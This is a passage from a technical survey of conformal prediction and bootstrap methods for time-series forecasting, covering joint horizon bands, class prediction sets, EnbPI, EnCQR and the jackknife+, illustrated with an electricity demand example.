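| AcMCP | 89.1% | 34.7 | 56.4 | 89.0% | 60.1 | 121.4 |

PID used the latest known error to predict the next one. This worked well for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, evidently because those errors are autocorrelated. AcMCP can't use this correlation, since its model assumes uncorrelated one-step errors. For forecasts an hour ahead, the latest known error is an hour old, and PID had the widest intervals and the worst score. AcMCP had the narrowest intervals at that horizon, but split conformal prediction scored slightly better. ACI produced some infinite intervals in four of the five Australian regions tested.

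Simple calibration at each horizon also did well in Sabashvili (2026), *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, a benchmark of 12-month forecasts for more than 3,000 sales series. With forecasts from ARIMA, a standard linear model, split conformal prediction at each horizon had significantly better Winkler scores than AcMCP or the α/H rule. But the comparison is unfair to the α/H rule, because the Winkler score is calculated separately for each month's interval and so penalises the extra width needed to cover the whole path.

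### Joint regions from simulated paths

Bootstrap methods that simulate a series step by step reproduce the dependence between horizons, because a large residual at one step affects the simulated values at later steps. Wolf and Wunderli use such a bootstrap to build a joint region from the largest scaled error across horizons, an idea that JANET later adapted to conformal prediction.

1. Simulate an artificial history and the H values that follow it.
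2. Refit the model to the artificial history, forecast the H values, and estimate the standard error of each forecast.
3. Divide each forecast error by its standard error and record the largest absolute result.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and find the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values, d. The band is ŷₕ ± d·σ̂ₕ, where σ̂ₕ is the standard error of the real forecast at horizon h.

Wolf and Wunderli advise against skipping the refit to save time, because doing so generally makes the simulated errors too small. Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the series grows. It assumes that the distribution of the simulated scaled errors approaches that of the real ones, but doesn't require the errors to be normal. If the scaled errors have the same distribution at every horizon, the band is also equally likely to miss the actual value at each hour.

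An older approach assumes normal errors and builds an ellipse around the forecast path. To read off limits for each hour, the user must enclose the ellipse in a box, which contains the true path more often than intended. For two independent normal quantities and 95% coverage, that box extends 2.45 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, whereas a box calibrated directly extends only 2.24.

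Wu's forward bootstrap could supply steps 1 and 2 for a neural network, although Wu's theory covers each horizon separately. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) instead stacks the next h values of a series into a vector and builds one region for the vector.

The demand network has no step-by-step simulation, and drawing a past error for each hour separately would destroy the dependence between hours. The operator can preserve it by drawing all 24 errors from the same past day. If those errors come from held-out data and the network stays fixed, the band based on the largest scaled error is almost identical to JANET's simpler version.

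English and colleagues compared the two approaches on forecasts of US economic growth over the next four quarters, using ARIMA and an 80% target. JANET covered 79% of paths, the joint bootstrap 78%, the α/H rule 83%, and the method based on normal errors 63%. Because the 100 test periods overlapped, the one-point difference between JANET and the bootstrap is not meaningful. The bootstrap took 91 minutes and JANET took seven.

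### Recursive and direct forecasts

A recursive forecaster predicts one step ahead and uses its prediction as an input for the next step. A direct forecaster, like the demand network, predicts every horizon from observed data alone.

Recursion can compound model error. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW above normal and the excess shrinks by 10% an hour, but the model has learned a rate of 5%. Its forecast for the first hour is 50 MW too high. Its forecast for 13 hours ahead is an excess of 513 MW, which is 259 MW above the true expected value of 254 MW.

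The mistake also makes the spread of the simulated paths too small. If the model has learned that the excess shrinks by 15% an hour, simulated noise dies away too quickly. The standard deviation of the simulated outcomes 24 hours ahead is then 17% too small, so with normal noise a 90% interval contains only 83% of outcomes, even if its centre is right. Refitting does not correct this kind of systematic bias. Conformal calibration at each horizon compensates with a wider band, because the real 24-hour errors it uses include whatever has accumulated.

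Stankevičiūtė and colleagues chose direct forecasts to avoid this accumulation. In *A general framework for multi-step ahead adaptive conformal heteroscedastic time series forecasting*, Sousa, Tomé and Moreira (2022) also used direct forecasts, in place of EnbPI's recursive ones. They aimed for coverage at each step, not over the whole path. They report narrower intervals and faster adaptation to change, but they also added quantile regression and ACI, so the gain over EnbPI can't be credited to direct forecasting alone.

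Recursive forecasting can give a smaller band than direct forecasting at similar coverage. For 14-day COVID-19 forecasts, Sun and Yu ran a network with seven-day outputs twice, feeding the first week's forecast into the second. The band covered 90.1% of paths with a mean size of 89.4, compared with 90.7% and 102.3 for a network that forecast all 14 days at once. The recursive version reached its target coverage only when they estimated a new copula for the second week. With the first week's copula, coverage was 88.2%.

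## Prediction sets when the forecast is a category

### Forecasting a label and labelling a recording

Some forecasters output a label instead of a number. For example, the operator might only want to know whether tomorrow's peak demand will fall, hold or rise compared with today's, where "hold" means a change of less than 200 MW. The counterpart of a prediction interval is a prediction set, such as {hold, rise}, which is meant to contain the actual label with probability 1 − α. The number of labels in the set replaces the interval's width as the measure of size.

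Here the label summarises a number, so a prediction interval for that number already gives a set of labels. If a 90% interval for the change runs from −100 to +700 MW, the set is {hold, rise}. Whenever the change lies in the interval, its label is in the set, so the set contains the true label at least as often as the interval contains the true change. Other labels, such as the stages of sleep, do not summarise a number, and the forecaster is usually a neural classifier that outputs a probability for each label.

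Labelling a whole recorded series is a different task from forecasting a label. For example, a classifier might decide whether an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is normal or abnormal. Each recording counts as one observation, as in the multi-series method of Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, so the conformal guarantee is exact if the recordings are exchangeable. But when the operator forecasts tomorrow's label, the calibration examples are earlier days of the same series, so only the weaker guarantees for dependent data apply.

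Recordings may not be exchangeable, because several can come from one patient. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, trained a neural network to classify EEG samples and tested it on patients who were not in the calibration set. All four conformal methods fell well short of their target coverage on a task with six types of event. The shortfall was smaller on the simpler task of telling normal from abnormal recordings.

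On their random split of the six-event data, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 53% of labels against an 80% target, and a version that calibrates on the most similar samples covered 87%. But a random split makes the samples exchangeable, so the ordinary method should cover at least 80% on average. The 53% suggests a fault somewhere in the experiment, so the 34-point gain is weak evidence for calibrating on similar samples.

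### Conformal sets from class probabilities

To apply split conformal prediction to labels, the operator only has to change the score. A common choice, according to *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025), is one minus the probability the classifier gives the label. The threshold q̂ is the same ranked calibration score as before, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q̂. The rank proof still applies even if the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

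This score applies the same threshold on easy and hard days. Suppose that on six days in ten the classifier correctly gives one label a probability of 1, and on the other four it correctly gives the labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, q̂ is 0.7, so the set contains all labels with a probability of at least 0.3. The set always contains the true label on easy days, but only 80% of the time on hard ones.

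### Adaptive prediction sets step by step

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, propose a score that corrects this imbalance. They start from the set one would choose if the true probabilities were known. If these probabilities were 0.6 for rise, 0.3 for hold and 0.1 for fall, one would add labels from the most probable to the least until the total reached 90%, giving {rise, hold}.

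A real classifier's probabilities may be wrong, so the method uses calibration data to decide what total the set should reach.

1. For each calibration day, rank the labels from most to least probable.
2. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1. The day's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above the actual one, plus U times the actual label's own probability.
3. Take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest score as the threshold q̂.
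4. For tomorrow, draw a new U, compute the score of every label in the same way, and keep the labels whose score is at most q̂.

If U is 0.5 for tomorrow, the scores are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for rise, 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 for hold and 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 for fall. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, q̂ is close to 0.9 and the set is {rise, hold}. If the classifier is overconfident, the actual label is often one it ranked low, which raises the calibration scores and therefore q̂. With q̂ = 0.96, the set would contain all three labels.

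The random number is needed because each label added to the set raises its coverage by a discrete step. Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, give the example of an air-quality index with six levels, whose probabilities for the next day are 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The three likeliest levels cover 89%, the four likeliest cover 98%, and no combination covers exactly 95%. A randomised set can cover 95% by including the fourth level two times out of three, since 0.89 + ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.95. The disadvantage is that two days with identical forecasts can get different sets.

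The table compares the two scores on the easy and hard days described above, with accurate probabilities and a large calibration set.

| | Easy days | Hard days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold: coverage | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| Probability threshold: mean set size | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive sets: coverage | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Adaptive sets: mean set size | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.54 |

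Adaptive sets are larger on average here and have slightly lower overall coverage, but they cover equally often on both kinds of day. They are empty on a tenth of the easy days, even though the label is certain. A user can avoid empty sets by always including the most likely label, which never lowers coverage.

Romano and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations with ten labels. They measured coverage in the worst slice of the data that contained at least a tenth of the cases. Even with exact probabilities, the plain threshold covered well under 90% there, while adaptive sets were slightly larger but reached the target. On images of handwritten digits, adaptive sets based on a neural network also reached the target, but those based on a random forest did not, probably because the forest's probabilities were poor. Romano and colleagues warn that the sets may not have the right coverage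 for time series.

### ERAPS for dependent data

Xu and Xie (2022), in *Conformal prediction set for time-series*, extend their regression method EnbPI to labels. Their method, ERAPS, works as follows.

1. Draw training observations with replacement and train a classifier on them. Repeat this to obtain an ensemble (30 neural networks in the experiments).
2. For each training observation, average the class probabilities from the networks that did not train on it, and compute the score of its actual label.
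3. For a new observation, average the ensemble's probabilities and compute the score of every label.
4. Keep the labels whose score is below the 1 − α quantile of the latest T scores. As actual labels arrive, replace the oldest scores with new ones.

The score is the adaptive score plus a penalty for low-ranked labels. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for the label in third place, 2 for fourth place, and so on. In the demand example with U = 0.5, the score for fall rises from 0.95 to 1.95, and the scores for rise and hold stay the same.

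Such a strong penalty makes the sets less adaptive. The third-ranked label always scores at least 1, and the top two never score more than 1. If the actual label is in the top two often enough to keep the threshold below 1, the set never includes the third label, even on days that are hard to forecast. With a higher threshold, any two sets that use the same threshold differ in size by at most one label. Xu and Xie intend the penalty to give small sets in easy cases and large sets in hard ones, but at this strength it mostly makes the sets the same size.

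Their coverage theorem replaces exchangeability with two assumptions. The scores computed from the true probabilities must be independent and share one distribution, and the ensemble's scores must be close to them. Without the penalty, adaptive scores meet the first assumption if the probabilities are correct given the full history. They are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, however strongly the labels depend on each other. With the penalty, their distribution depends on how likely a low-ranked label is that day. The theorem also gives an explicit bound on the loss of coverage, but the bound's first term is 88 percentage points for a year of hourly data, twice EnbPI's.

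Xu and Xie tested ERAPS on three datasets: identifying a location in Melbourne from its pedestrian counts, classifying land from satellite images over time, and recognising digits from pen movements. The table shows their results for a 90% target.

| Method | Pedestrians: coverage | Set size | Crops: coverage | Set size | Digits: coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAPS | 90% | 1.04 | 90% | 2.87 | 89% | 0.91 |
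| Same score, split conformal | 92% | 3.00 | 91% | 3.40 | 88% | 0.91 |
| Adaptive sets, split conformal | 91% | 3.00 | 90% | 3.32 | 90% | 0.96 |
| Estimated probabilities, no calibration | 81% | 1.37 | 92% | 3.50 | 89% | 0.95 |

On the pedestrian data, ERAPS's prediction sets contained about a third as many labels as those of the split methods, but on the digits they were little or no smaller. The comparison does not show that ERAPS handles dependence better, because the split methods also reached or nearly reached 90% coverage. Its smaller sets may come from averaging 30 networks and from training on all the data, whereas the split version held half back. All three tasks classify series that have already been recorded, so they do not test forecasts of the next label in a sequence.

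On the pedestrian data, coverage varied widely by location and set size, which the overall figure does not show. ERAPS sets covered 98% of the series from the underpass at Flinders Street Station but only 72% of those from Webb Bridge. Coverage was also lower for larger sets, which indicate more uncertainty. Sets with two or three labels contained the right one 70% of the time, compared with 91% for smaller sets.

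### Coverage for each class

Class-wise coverage requires

P{Y ∈ C(X) | Y = c} ≥ 1 − α

for every label c. This matters most for rare labels. Suppose the operator adds a fourth label, "surge", which applies to 2% of days. A set that always contains the other three labels covers 98% of days and misses every surge.

Calibrating each label separately fixes this. The threshold for "surge" comes only from the scores of past surges, and tomorrow's set includes the label if its score is at most that threshold. The rank proof then applies within each class, so only examples with the same label need to be exchangeable. The guarantee still holds if surges become more frequent, as long as the distribution of their scores stays the same.

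The drawback is that every label needs its own calibration data. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine examples of each label, but a year has only about seven surges. With so few, the threshold for "surge" is infinite, so every prediction set includes that label.

*Smarter Together* (2025) predicts sleep stages from EEG segments, using a separate threshold for each stage. A 95% set might be {N2, REM}, where N2 is a stage of non-REM sleep. The guarantee is about the procedure, so among many segments that are truly REM, at least 95% should get a set that contains REM. The paper describes the patient's true stage as being in this particular set with at least 95% probability, but any particular set may be much less reliable.

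In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues measured how much separate thresholds help. Their neural classifier learns a logical formula for each class, such as that a vessel's x-coordinate stays above 37.1 from step 41 to step 56. The score measures how far a trajectory violates the pattern of formulas that a class requires. They used data on vessel movements, simulated trajectories and robot-arm movements from the CALVIN benchmark. Some CALVIN segments share recorded frames, so they kept those together when splitting the data. The target coverage was 90%. For the first two datasets, the table shows coverage for the class that pooled calibration covered worst, and for CALVIN it shows the lowest coverage of any class.

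| Dataset | Classes | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 3 | 79.4% | about 92% |
| Simulated | 7 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| CALVIN | 12 | 75.0% | 87.0% |

On the simulated data, one class was covered less than half the time, but overall coverage didn't show this because the other six classes were at or above the target. Separate thresholds raised the mean set size from 1.13 to 1.25 on CALVIN and barely changed it on the other two datasets. The remaining shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance. CALVIN averages only 38 calibration and 38 test examples per class, so a class's measured coverage varies by about 6 percentage points.

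Separate thresholds can also fail if the data change. Xu and Xie considered them for ERAPS but rejected them because thresholds set on the training data became too small for some labels. A pooled threshold was less vulnerable, probably because classes with large scores raised it for every class.

### Adaptive conformal inference with labels

Adaptive conformal inference works unchanged for categories, because its update uses only whether the last set contained the actual label. The set contains every label when the miscoverage level is below zero and none when it is above one, so the long-run coverage bound is the same as for intervals.

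It also permits the same useless solutions, such as alternating between the full set and the empty one. To keep sets small as conditions change, Hajihashemi and Shen (2024), in *Multi-model Ensemble Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Environments*, run several classifiers, each with its own adaptive level, and choose among them at random, favouring those with low recent losses. Each loss depends on how far the classifier's level was from the one at which the actual label would just have entered the set, not only on whether the set contained the label. In their tests, the method gave smaller sets than the alternatives, with coverage close to the target.

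Long-run coverage does not guarantee coverage of rare labels either, since a method could miss every surge and still reach 90%. The operator could give each label its own level and update it only on days when that label occurs. The long-run bound then applies to each label separately, but it tightens slowly. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, the sets can still miss three of the first seven surges, a miss rate of 43% instead of 10%.

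### Resampling and simulating labels

The residual bootstrap has no counterpart for labels, because "rise" minus "hold" is not a quantity. Coding the labels as −1, 0 and 1 does not help, because adding a drawn residual of 1 to a forecast of 1 gives a simulated outcome of 2, which is not a label.

Pairs and block resampling still work, because they reuse real inputs with their real labels. The other option is to simulate labels from the fitted class probabilities. If the classifier gives "rise" a probability of 0.6, the simulated label is "rise" in 60% of draws. The bootstrap adds the drawn label to the history, computes new probabilities and draws again. *New bootstrap tests for categorical time series* (2023) uses both approaches to test whether two series come from the same process, not to forecast.

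Simulation works best when the classifier's only inputs are past labels. If the classifier also uses demand and weather, the bootstrap needs artificial values for those too. An overconfident classifier gives probabilities near 1 to labels that are uncertain, which makes the artificial histories too predictable. Networks retrained on these histories will probably be overconfident as well.

In a Markov chain, the next label depends only on the current one, so blocks can be resampled without damaging the dependence at the joins if they are cut in the right places. *Regenerative bootstrap for β-null recurrent Markov chains* (2024) describes cutting the series each time it returns to a chosen state. The operator could, for example, cut at every "hold". What follows a "hold" does not depend on what came before it, so the blocks are independent and can go in any order. This is of little use for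 a network that takes a whole day of demand as input, because exactly the same inputs almost never recur.

### Why an interval for a probability is not a prediction set

A bootstrap can estimate how uncertain a class probability is, but this differs from the uncertainty about which label will occur. Faymonville and colleagues reverse the usual order by having the user choose a set of labels first. Their method then estimates the probability that the next label is in that set, with a bootstrap confidence interval for that probability.

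Suppose the operator chooses {hold, rise} and, of 300 past days in the same state as today, 270 were followed by one of these labels. The estimated probability that the set contains tomorrow's label is 0.90, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 0.93. With 3,000 such days and the same proportion, the interval would narrow to between 0.89 and 0.91, but demand would still have a 10% chance of falling tomorrow. The 95% is the confidence level for estimating the unknown probability, and {hold, rise} would remain a 90% set even if that probability were known to be exactly 0.90.

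Faymonville and colleagues' theory covers stationary series in which the next value depends on the current one, and they explain how to extend it to longer histories. They estimate probabilities from either observed frequencies or a fitted model, and include a bootstrap for cases where the model is wrong. The interval is then for the probability under the best-fitting model of the chosen type, which may differ from the true probability.

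### Building a set from averaged probabilities

The operator can build a prediction set from retrained classifiers by averaging their class probabilities and adding labels in descending order of probability until the total reaches 90%. Averaging often reduces overconfidence. Suppose the original network gives "rise" a probability of 95%, and two retrained networks give 73% and 99%. The corresponding log-odds are 3, 1 and 5, so on that scale one retrained network is as far below the original as the other is above it. The retrained networks' average probability is 86%, so the 90% set grows from one label to at least two.

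This correction is unreliable. If the retrained networks had given 92% and 98%, the average would have stayed at 95% and the set would not have changed. Averaging also can't remove overconfidence that all the networks share. In Xu and Xie's tests, uncalibrated sets covered 81% of the pedestrian series, although their coverage was close to or above the target on the other two datasets.

If the data are exchangeable, the operator can train the whole ensemble on one part of the data, treat the averaged probabilities as the output of a single classifier, and calibrate the threshold on the rest. The usual guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage then holds.

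Averaging conformal p-values across bootstrap samples weakens the coverage guarantee. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) train a classifier on each of 100 bootstrap samples and calibrate it on the observations left out of that sample. Each round gives every label a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores, including the label's own, that are at least as large as the label's score. An ordinary conformal set contains the labels whose p-value exceeds α. Zhou and Zhan average the 100 p-values so that the result depends less on how a small dataset is divided, and acknowledge that the average is no longer an exact p-value. For exchangeable data, a set based on the average still covers with probability at least 1 − 2α, because twice an average of valid p-values is also a valid p-value. They tested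 logistic regression on X-rays, gas-sensor readings and gene activity, so their results do not show how the method would perform on neural forecasts of a dependent series.

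## Computational cost, and conformal bands built from bootstrap ensembles

### Trainings, forecasts and storage

Conformal and bootstrap methods differ most in how many training runs they need. Split conformal prediction needs one, and an ensemble of 30 networks needs 30. Wu's forward bootstrap needs 1,001, one for the original network and one for each of 1,000 artificial histories. The table compares the methods for one-step-ahead forecasts with the 109,313-parameter network from the bootstrap section, assuming two hours per training run and four bytes per parameter.

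| | Split conformal | Ensemble of 30 | Forward bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | 30 | 1,001 |
| Time on one machine | 2 hours | 2.5 days | 83 days |
| Time on 30 machines | 2 hours | 2 hours | 70 hours |
| Network evaluations per new forecast | 1 | 30 | 1,001 |
| Storage for the networks | 0.4 MB | 13 MB | 438 MB |

The 30 ensemble networks do not depend on each other, so they can all train at the same time. The 1,000 refits can also run in parallel, but only after the original network has been trained, because it generates their histories.

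Forecasting takes little compute by comparison, except when the bootstrap simulates several steps. If each refitted network averages 1,000 simulated paths over 24 steps, a new 24-hour forecast takes about 24 million network evaluations.

The operator can reuse the refitted networks when the forecast origin moves. Wu's algorithm overwrites the last values of each artificial history only after training on it, so the refitted networks do not depend on the latest readings. When a new reading arrives, the operator inserts it and recomputes only the forecasts, simulated outcomes and roots. Thombs and Schucany's backward simulation does not allow this, because every artificial history ends with the latest observations and a new origin requires new histories. If the operator retrains the original network, all the forward refits become out of date.

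### From the jackknife+ to out-of-bag predictions

Split conformal prediction is cheap partly because it keeps data out of training. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes a method that uses every observation for both training and calibration. For each past observation i, the operator trains a network f̂₋ᵢ on all the others and records its absolute error Rᵢ on the missing one. The ordinary jackknife puts these errors around a single forecast, but the jackknife+ uses every f̂₋ᵢ to forecast tonight's demand too. Its interval runs from

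the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ

to

the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

For example, if one of these networks missed its own observation by 400 MW and forecasts 17,900 MW for tonight, it adds 17,500 MW to the lower list and 18,300 MW to the upper one.

If the data are exchangeable, this interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, for any data distribution and training procedure. The ordinary jackknife lacks this guarantee because its forecast comes from a network trained on one more observation than the networks used to compute its errors.

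The jackknife+ needs one training run per observation, which for ten years of hourly data would take 20 years on one machine. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) extends the method to grouped data by leaving out one group at a time. With weeks as groups, the operator would need about 520 runs, or 43 days.

Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, avoid the extra training by reusing a bootstrap ensemble. Each network trains on a resample that omits some observations, so the average of the networks trained without observation i, called an out-of-bag prediction, can replace f̂₋ᵢ. The rest of the method is the same as the jackknife+.

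A resample contains about 63% of the observations on average, so each observation is missing from about 37% of the resamples. With 30 networks, the number that can give an out-of-bag prediction for a given observation averages about 11, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The chance that all 30 have trained on it is about one in a million. With only ten networks, about 1% of the observations would have no out-of-bag prediction.

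An average of 11 networks is slightly less accurate than an average of the full ensemble of 30, so the out-of-bag errors are slightly too large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 300 MW and the individual forecasts scatter independently around their common mean with a standard deviation of 150 MW. Averaging reduces that scatter to 45 MW with 11 networks and 27 MW with 30. With the noise included, the standard deviations of the two total errors differ by less than 1%.

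The method adds no training runs for someone who was already going to train an ensemble, but an operator with a single network would have to train 30 networks instead of one. Applying the jackknife+ directly to the ensemble would take far more, 30 × 87,600 or about 2.6 million training runs.

The worst-case guarantee is again 1 − 2α for exchangeable data, but it requires the number of networks to be random. Tonight's observation is missing from every resample, whereas each past observation appears in most of them, and this breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. Kim and colleagues restore it by treating the resamples as draws from all n + 1 observations, including tonight's, and keeping only those without tonight's. The number kept has a binomial distribution. To get about 30 networks on average, the operator would start with 82 hypothetical resamples, draw at random how many to keep, and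 train only that many networks.

### EnbPI step by step

EnbPI adapts this idea to time series. The current version works as follows.

1. Draw B resamples of the T training observations with replacement and train a network on each.
2. For each training observation, average the forecasts of the networks that did not train on it, and record the signed residual.
3. For a new time, average the forecasts of all the out-of-bag ensembles. This is nearly the same as averaging all B networks.
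4. Find the narrowest range between two quantiles of the residuals, β and 1 − α + β, where β lies between 0 and α. Add the two quantiles to the forecast to get the interval.
5. After every s new outcomes, add their residuals to the list and remove the s oldest. Do not retrain the networks.

Step 4 makes the interval asymmetric when the residuals are skewed. Suppose the 5% and 95% quantiles of the residuals are −400 and +700 MW, and the 1% and 91% quantiles are −520 and +540 MW. Both ranges contain 90% of the residuals, but the second is 40 MW narrower.

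Xu and Xie find that 20 to 50 networks are enough. A larger s means forecasting longer without feedback, which widens the intervals and reduces coverage. When readings are missing, Xu and Xie suggest drawing larger resamples from the remaining data and leaving the missing times out of the residual window.

EnbPI uses a common centre for the interval and a moving set of residuals, unlike the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, so it does not inherit that method's 1 − 2α guarantee. Its own theorem assumes that the forecasts approach the true rule. Xu and Xie note that EnbPI becomes the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, and regains the guarantee for exchangeable data, if the user fixes the residuals, draws B at random and builds the interval as Kim and colleagues do.

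EnbPI uses out-of-bag residuals only until new forecast errors replace them. After T new outcomes, the window contains only ordinary forecast errors of the full ensemble, and EnbPI is then the same as calibrating a fixed forecaster on its T latest errors. Replacing all the residuals takes as long as the period the training data covers. With ten years of hourly data, each day replaces only 24 of the 87,600 residuals. An operator who wants the band to react within weeks needs a window much shorter than T.

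### Resampling that ignores time order

Zaffran and colleagues object that EnbPI's bootstrap is not suited to time series, because it draws observations independently. A resample that omits the 6 p.m. observation still includes the 5 p.m. or 7 p.m. observation from the same evening about 86% of the time. Correlated noise then makes the out-of-bag error at 6 p.m. too small, as it does with a random split into training and calibration data. In their simulations, EnbPI lost coverage as autocorrelation increased. They also criticise the original version for centring the interval on a high quantile of the out-of-bag forecasts instead of their mean. Xu and Xie corrected this in a later version.

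The later version also specifies the block bootstrap for resampling, but this does not answer the main objection. It divides the T observations into T blocks, so each block contains one observation and the draws are as independent as before. A user has to choose longer blocks to preserve any dependence.

With week-long blocks, each week is still absent from about 37% of the resamples. An hour in the middle of an omitted week is about three and a half days from the nearest outcome in the training set, and only hours near the ends of the week have close neighbours there. Even with longer blocks, networks can train on data from after the omitted week, as they can with cross-conformal folds. If demand patterns changed after 2018, the out-of-bag errors for that year understate the errors a forecaster would have made at the time.

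### Ensembles of quantile networks

EnbPI gives every prediction interval the same width until the next update. EnCQR, from *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen, 2022), replaces EnbPI's point forecasts with quantiles and its bootstrap samples with consecutive blocks of data.

1. Divide the training series into B blocks that do not overlap, and train a network on each to output the 5% and 95% quantiles.
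2. For each training observation, average the quantiles from the B − 1 networks trained on the other blocks.
3. Score the two ends separately, by how far the outcome lies below the lower quantile and how far it lies above the upper one.
4. For a new forecast, average the quantiles of all B networks and move each end outwards by a quantile of its own scores.
5. Replace the oldest scores with new ones after every s outcomes.

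The published algorithm uses the 1 − α quantile of the scores at each end, which would allow a total miss rate of about 2α. Keeping the total at α requires the 1 − α/2 quantile, and the measured coverage of about 90% suggests that the experiments used that quantile.

Input windows must not cross block boundaries, so each block loses one score per time step in the input window. With three blocks and a week of hourly input, the loss is 3 × 168 = 504 scores, which is negligible for a ten-year series. Each of the three networks trains on a third of the data, so the total training time is close to that of one network trained on all of it. However, each network has much less training data than a bootstrap network.

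Jensen and colleagues compared EnCQR with EnbPI and with uncalibrated quantile networks. The table shows their results for an LSTM with nominal 90% intervals. Widths are given as a share of the series' range.

| Series | EnCQR: coverage | Width | EnbPI: coverage | Width | Raw quantiles: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 90.0% | 0.35 | 91.0% | 0.63 | 91.0% | 0.37 |
| Wind power | 91.5% | 0.86 | 90.1% | 0.97 | 89.4% | 0.71 |
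| Norwegian household demand | 90.9% | 0.24 | 98.0% | 0.37 | 90.0% | 0.28 |
| One Portuguese customer's demand | 88.4% | 0.21 | 88.0% | 0.22 | 67.5% | 0.13 |

EnCQR's intervals were 44% narrower than EnbPI's on solar power, where error size varies greatly over the day. The raw quantiles did almost as well there, so most of the gain came from quantile regression. Calibration mattered for the Portuguese customer, where a third of the outcomes fell outside the raw intervals.

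The comparison may be unfair to EnbPI, because EnbPI also used only three networks, far fewer than Xu and Xie recommend. With three ordinary resamples, a quarter of the observations have no out-of-bag prediction, and another 44% have a prediction from only one network. In the example above, the errors of a single network are about 7% larger than those of an average of three, so EnbPI's intervals would be too wide.

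AEnbMIMOCQR, the method of Sousa and colleagues, adds two parts to EnCQR. Each network outputs the quantiles for all horizons at once ("MIMO" stands for multi-input multi-output), and adaptive conformal inference adjusts the miscoverage level as batches of outcomes arrive. Direct output also reduces the computation needed for a 24-hour forecast from 720 successive evaluations, for an ensemble of 30 recursive networks, to 30. The level and the scores both adapt without retraining the ensemble. But these adjustments can't improve the point forecast, so if demand changes permanently, the band stays valid over the long run only by becoming wider.

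### One ensemble for both approaches

An ensemble trained on resampled pairs or blocks provides the components of both a conformal band and a bootstrap band. Its average is the point forecast, its out-of-bag residuals set the conformal width, and the spread of its forecasts approximates the estimation error. Wu's refitted networks cannot give out-of-bag predictions, because the network that generated their histories learned from every observation.

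Adding the spread to the out-of-bag residuals would count estimation error twice, because the residuals already contain it. In the running example, this would raise the standard deviation from 335 to 367 MW and make the band about 10% too wide.

A better use for the spread is in the nonconformity score. The operator can divide each out-of-bag residual by

σ̂(x) = √(noise variance + spread²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the forecasts for that input. This would make the band about 40% wider on the hottest evening in the earlier example than on an ordinary one, as refitting did, but calibration would also correct the band's overall size. For past observations, the spread must also come only from networks that did not train on them. A standard deviation computed from 11 forecasts is imprecise, with a typical error of about 22%, so this score works best when the spread varies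 a lot between inputs.

### Bootstraps with fewer or shorter refits

Wu's algorithm draws one simulated outcome for each refitted network. Training a network takes much longer than drawing outcomes, so the operator can save most of the computing time by drawing many outcomes for each network. Suppose again that the noise and the estimation error are normal, with standard deviations of 300 MW and 150 MW. With 1,000 refits and one outcome each, the standard error of each endpoint of a 90% interval is about 22 MW. About 60 refits with hundreds of outcomes each give the same precision, because the noise makes up four-fifths of the variance and the extra outcomes average it out. Training then takes five days on one machine instead of 83.

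With even fewer refits, the operator can just estimate the standard deviation of the estimation error from them and assume a normal shape. An estimate from five refits is typically off by about a third. An estimate of 100 or 200 MW instead of 150 MW would put the total at 316 or 361 MW instead of 335 MW, an error of at most 8%. This method works less well for a confidence interval around the mean forecast, which doesn't include the noise, so the error in the estimate affects its full width. A 90% interval from five refits then has to extend 2.02 estimated standard deviations instead of 1.645.

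Kim and colleagues' method also works with random halves of the data drawn without replacement, which cuts each training run from about two hours to one. It also lets 15 of 30 networks, instead of 11, make out-of-sample predictions for each observation. The loss of information is modest because a full bootstrap sample contains only 63% of the distinct observations.

Half-samples also need no rescaling when the data are independent and the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Forecasts from random halves then scatter around the full-data forecast about as much as the full-data forecast scatters around the truth. Smaller subsamples exaggerate the scatter, by a factor of √3 for quarters, and the operator must scale it down. A neural network's error may shrink at a different rate, in which case the right factor is unknown.

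Starting each refit from the original network's weights would also save time, but the new networks would probably stay too close to the original and understate the estimation error. No shortcut removes the bias that made Wu's refitted intervals too narrow on the sine series.

### Retraining as the series grows

A conformal method takes little computation only while the network stays fixed. Zaffran and colleagues refit the forecaster and recalibrated on the newest data before each forecast, both for adaptive conformal inference and for their sequential version of split conformal prediction. Refitting brought coverage closer to the target, especially under strong dependence. Their French electricity price forecasts used a separate forest for each hour of the day, so refitting daily for a year takes 8,760 fits.

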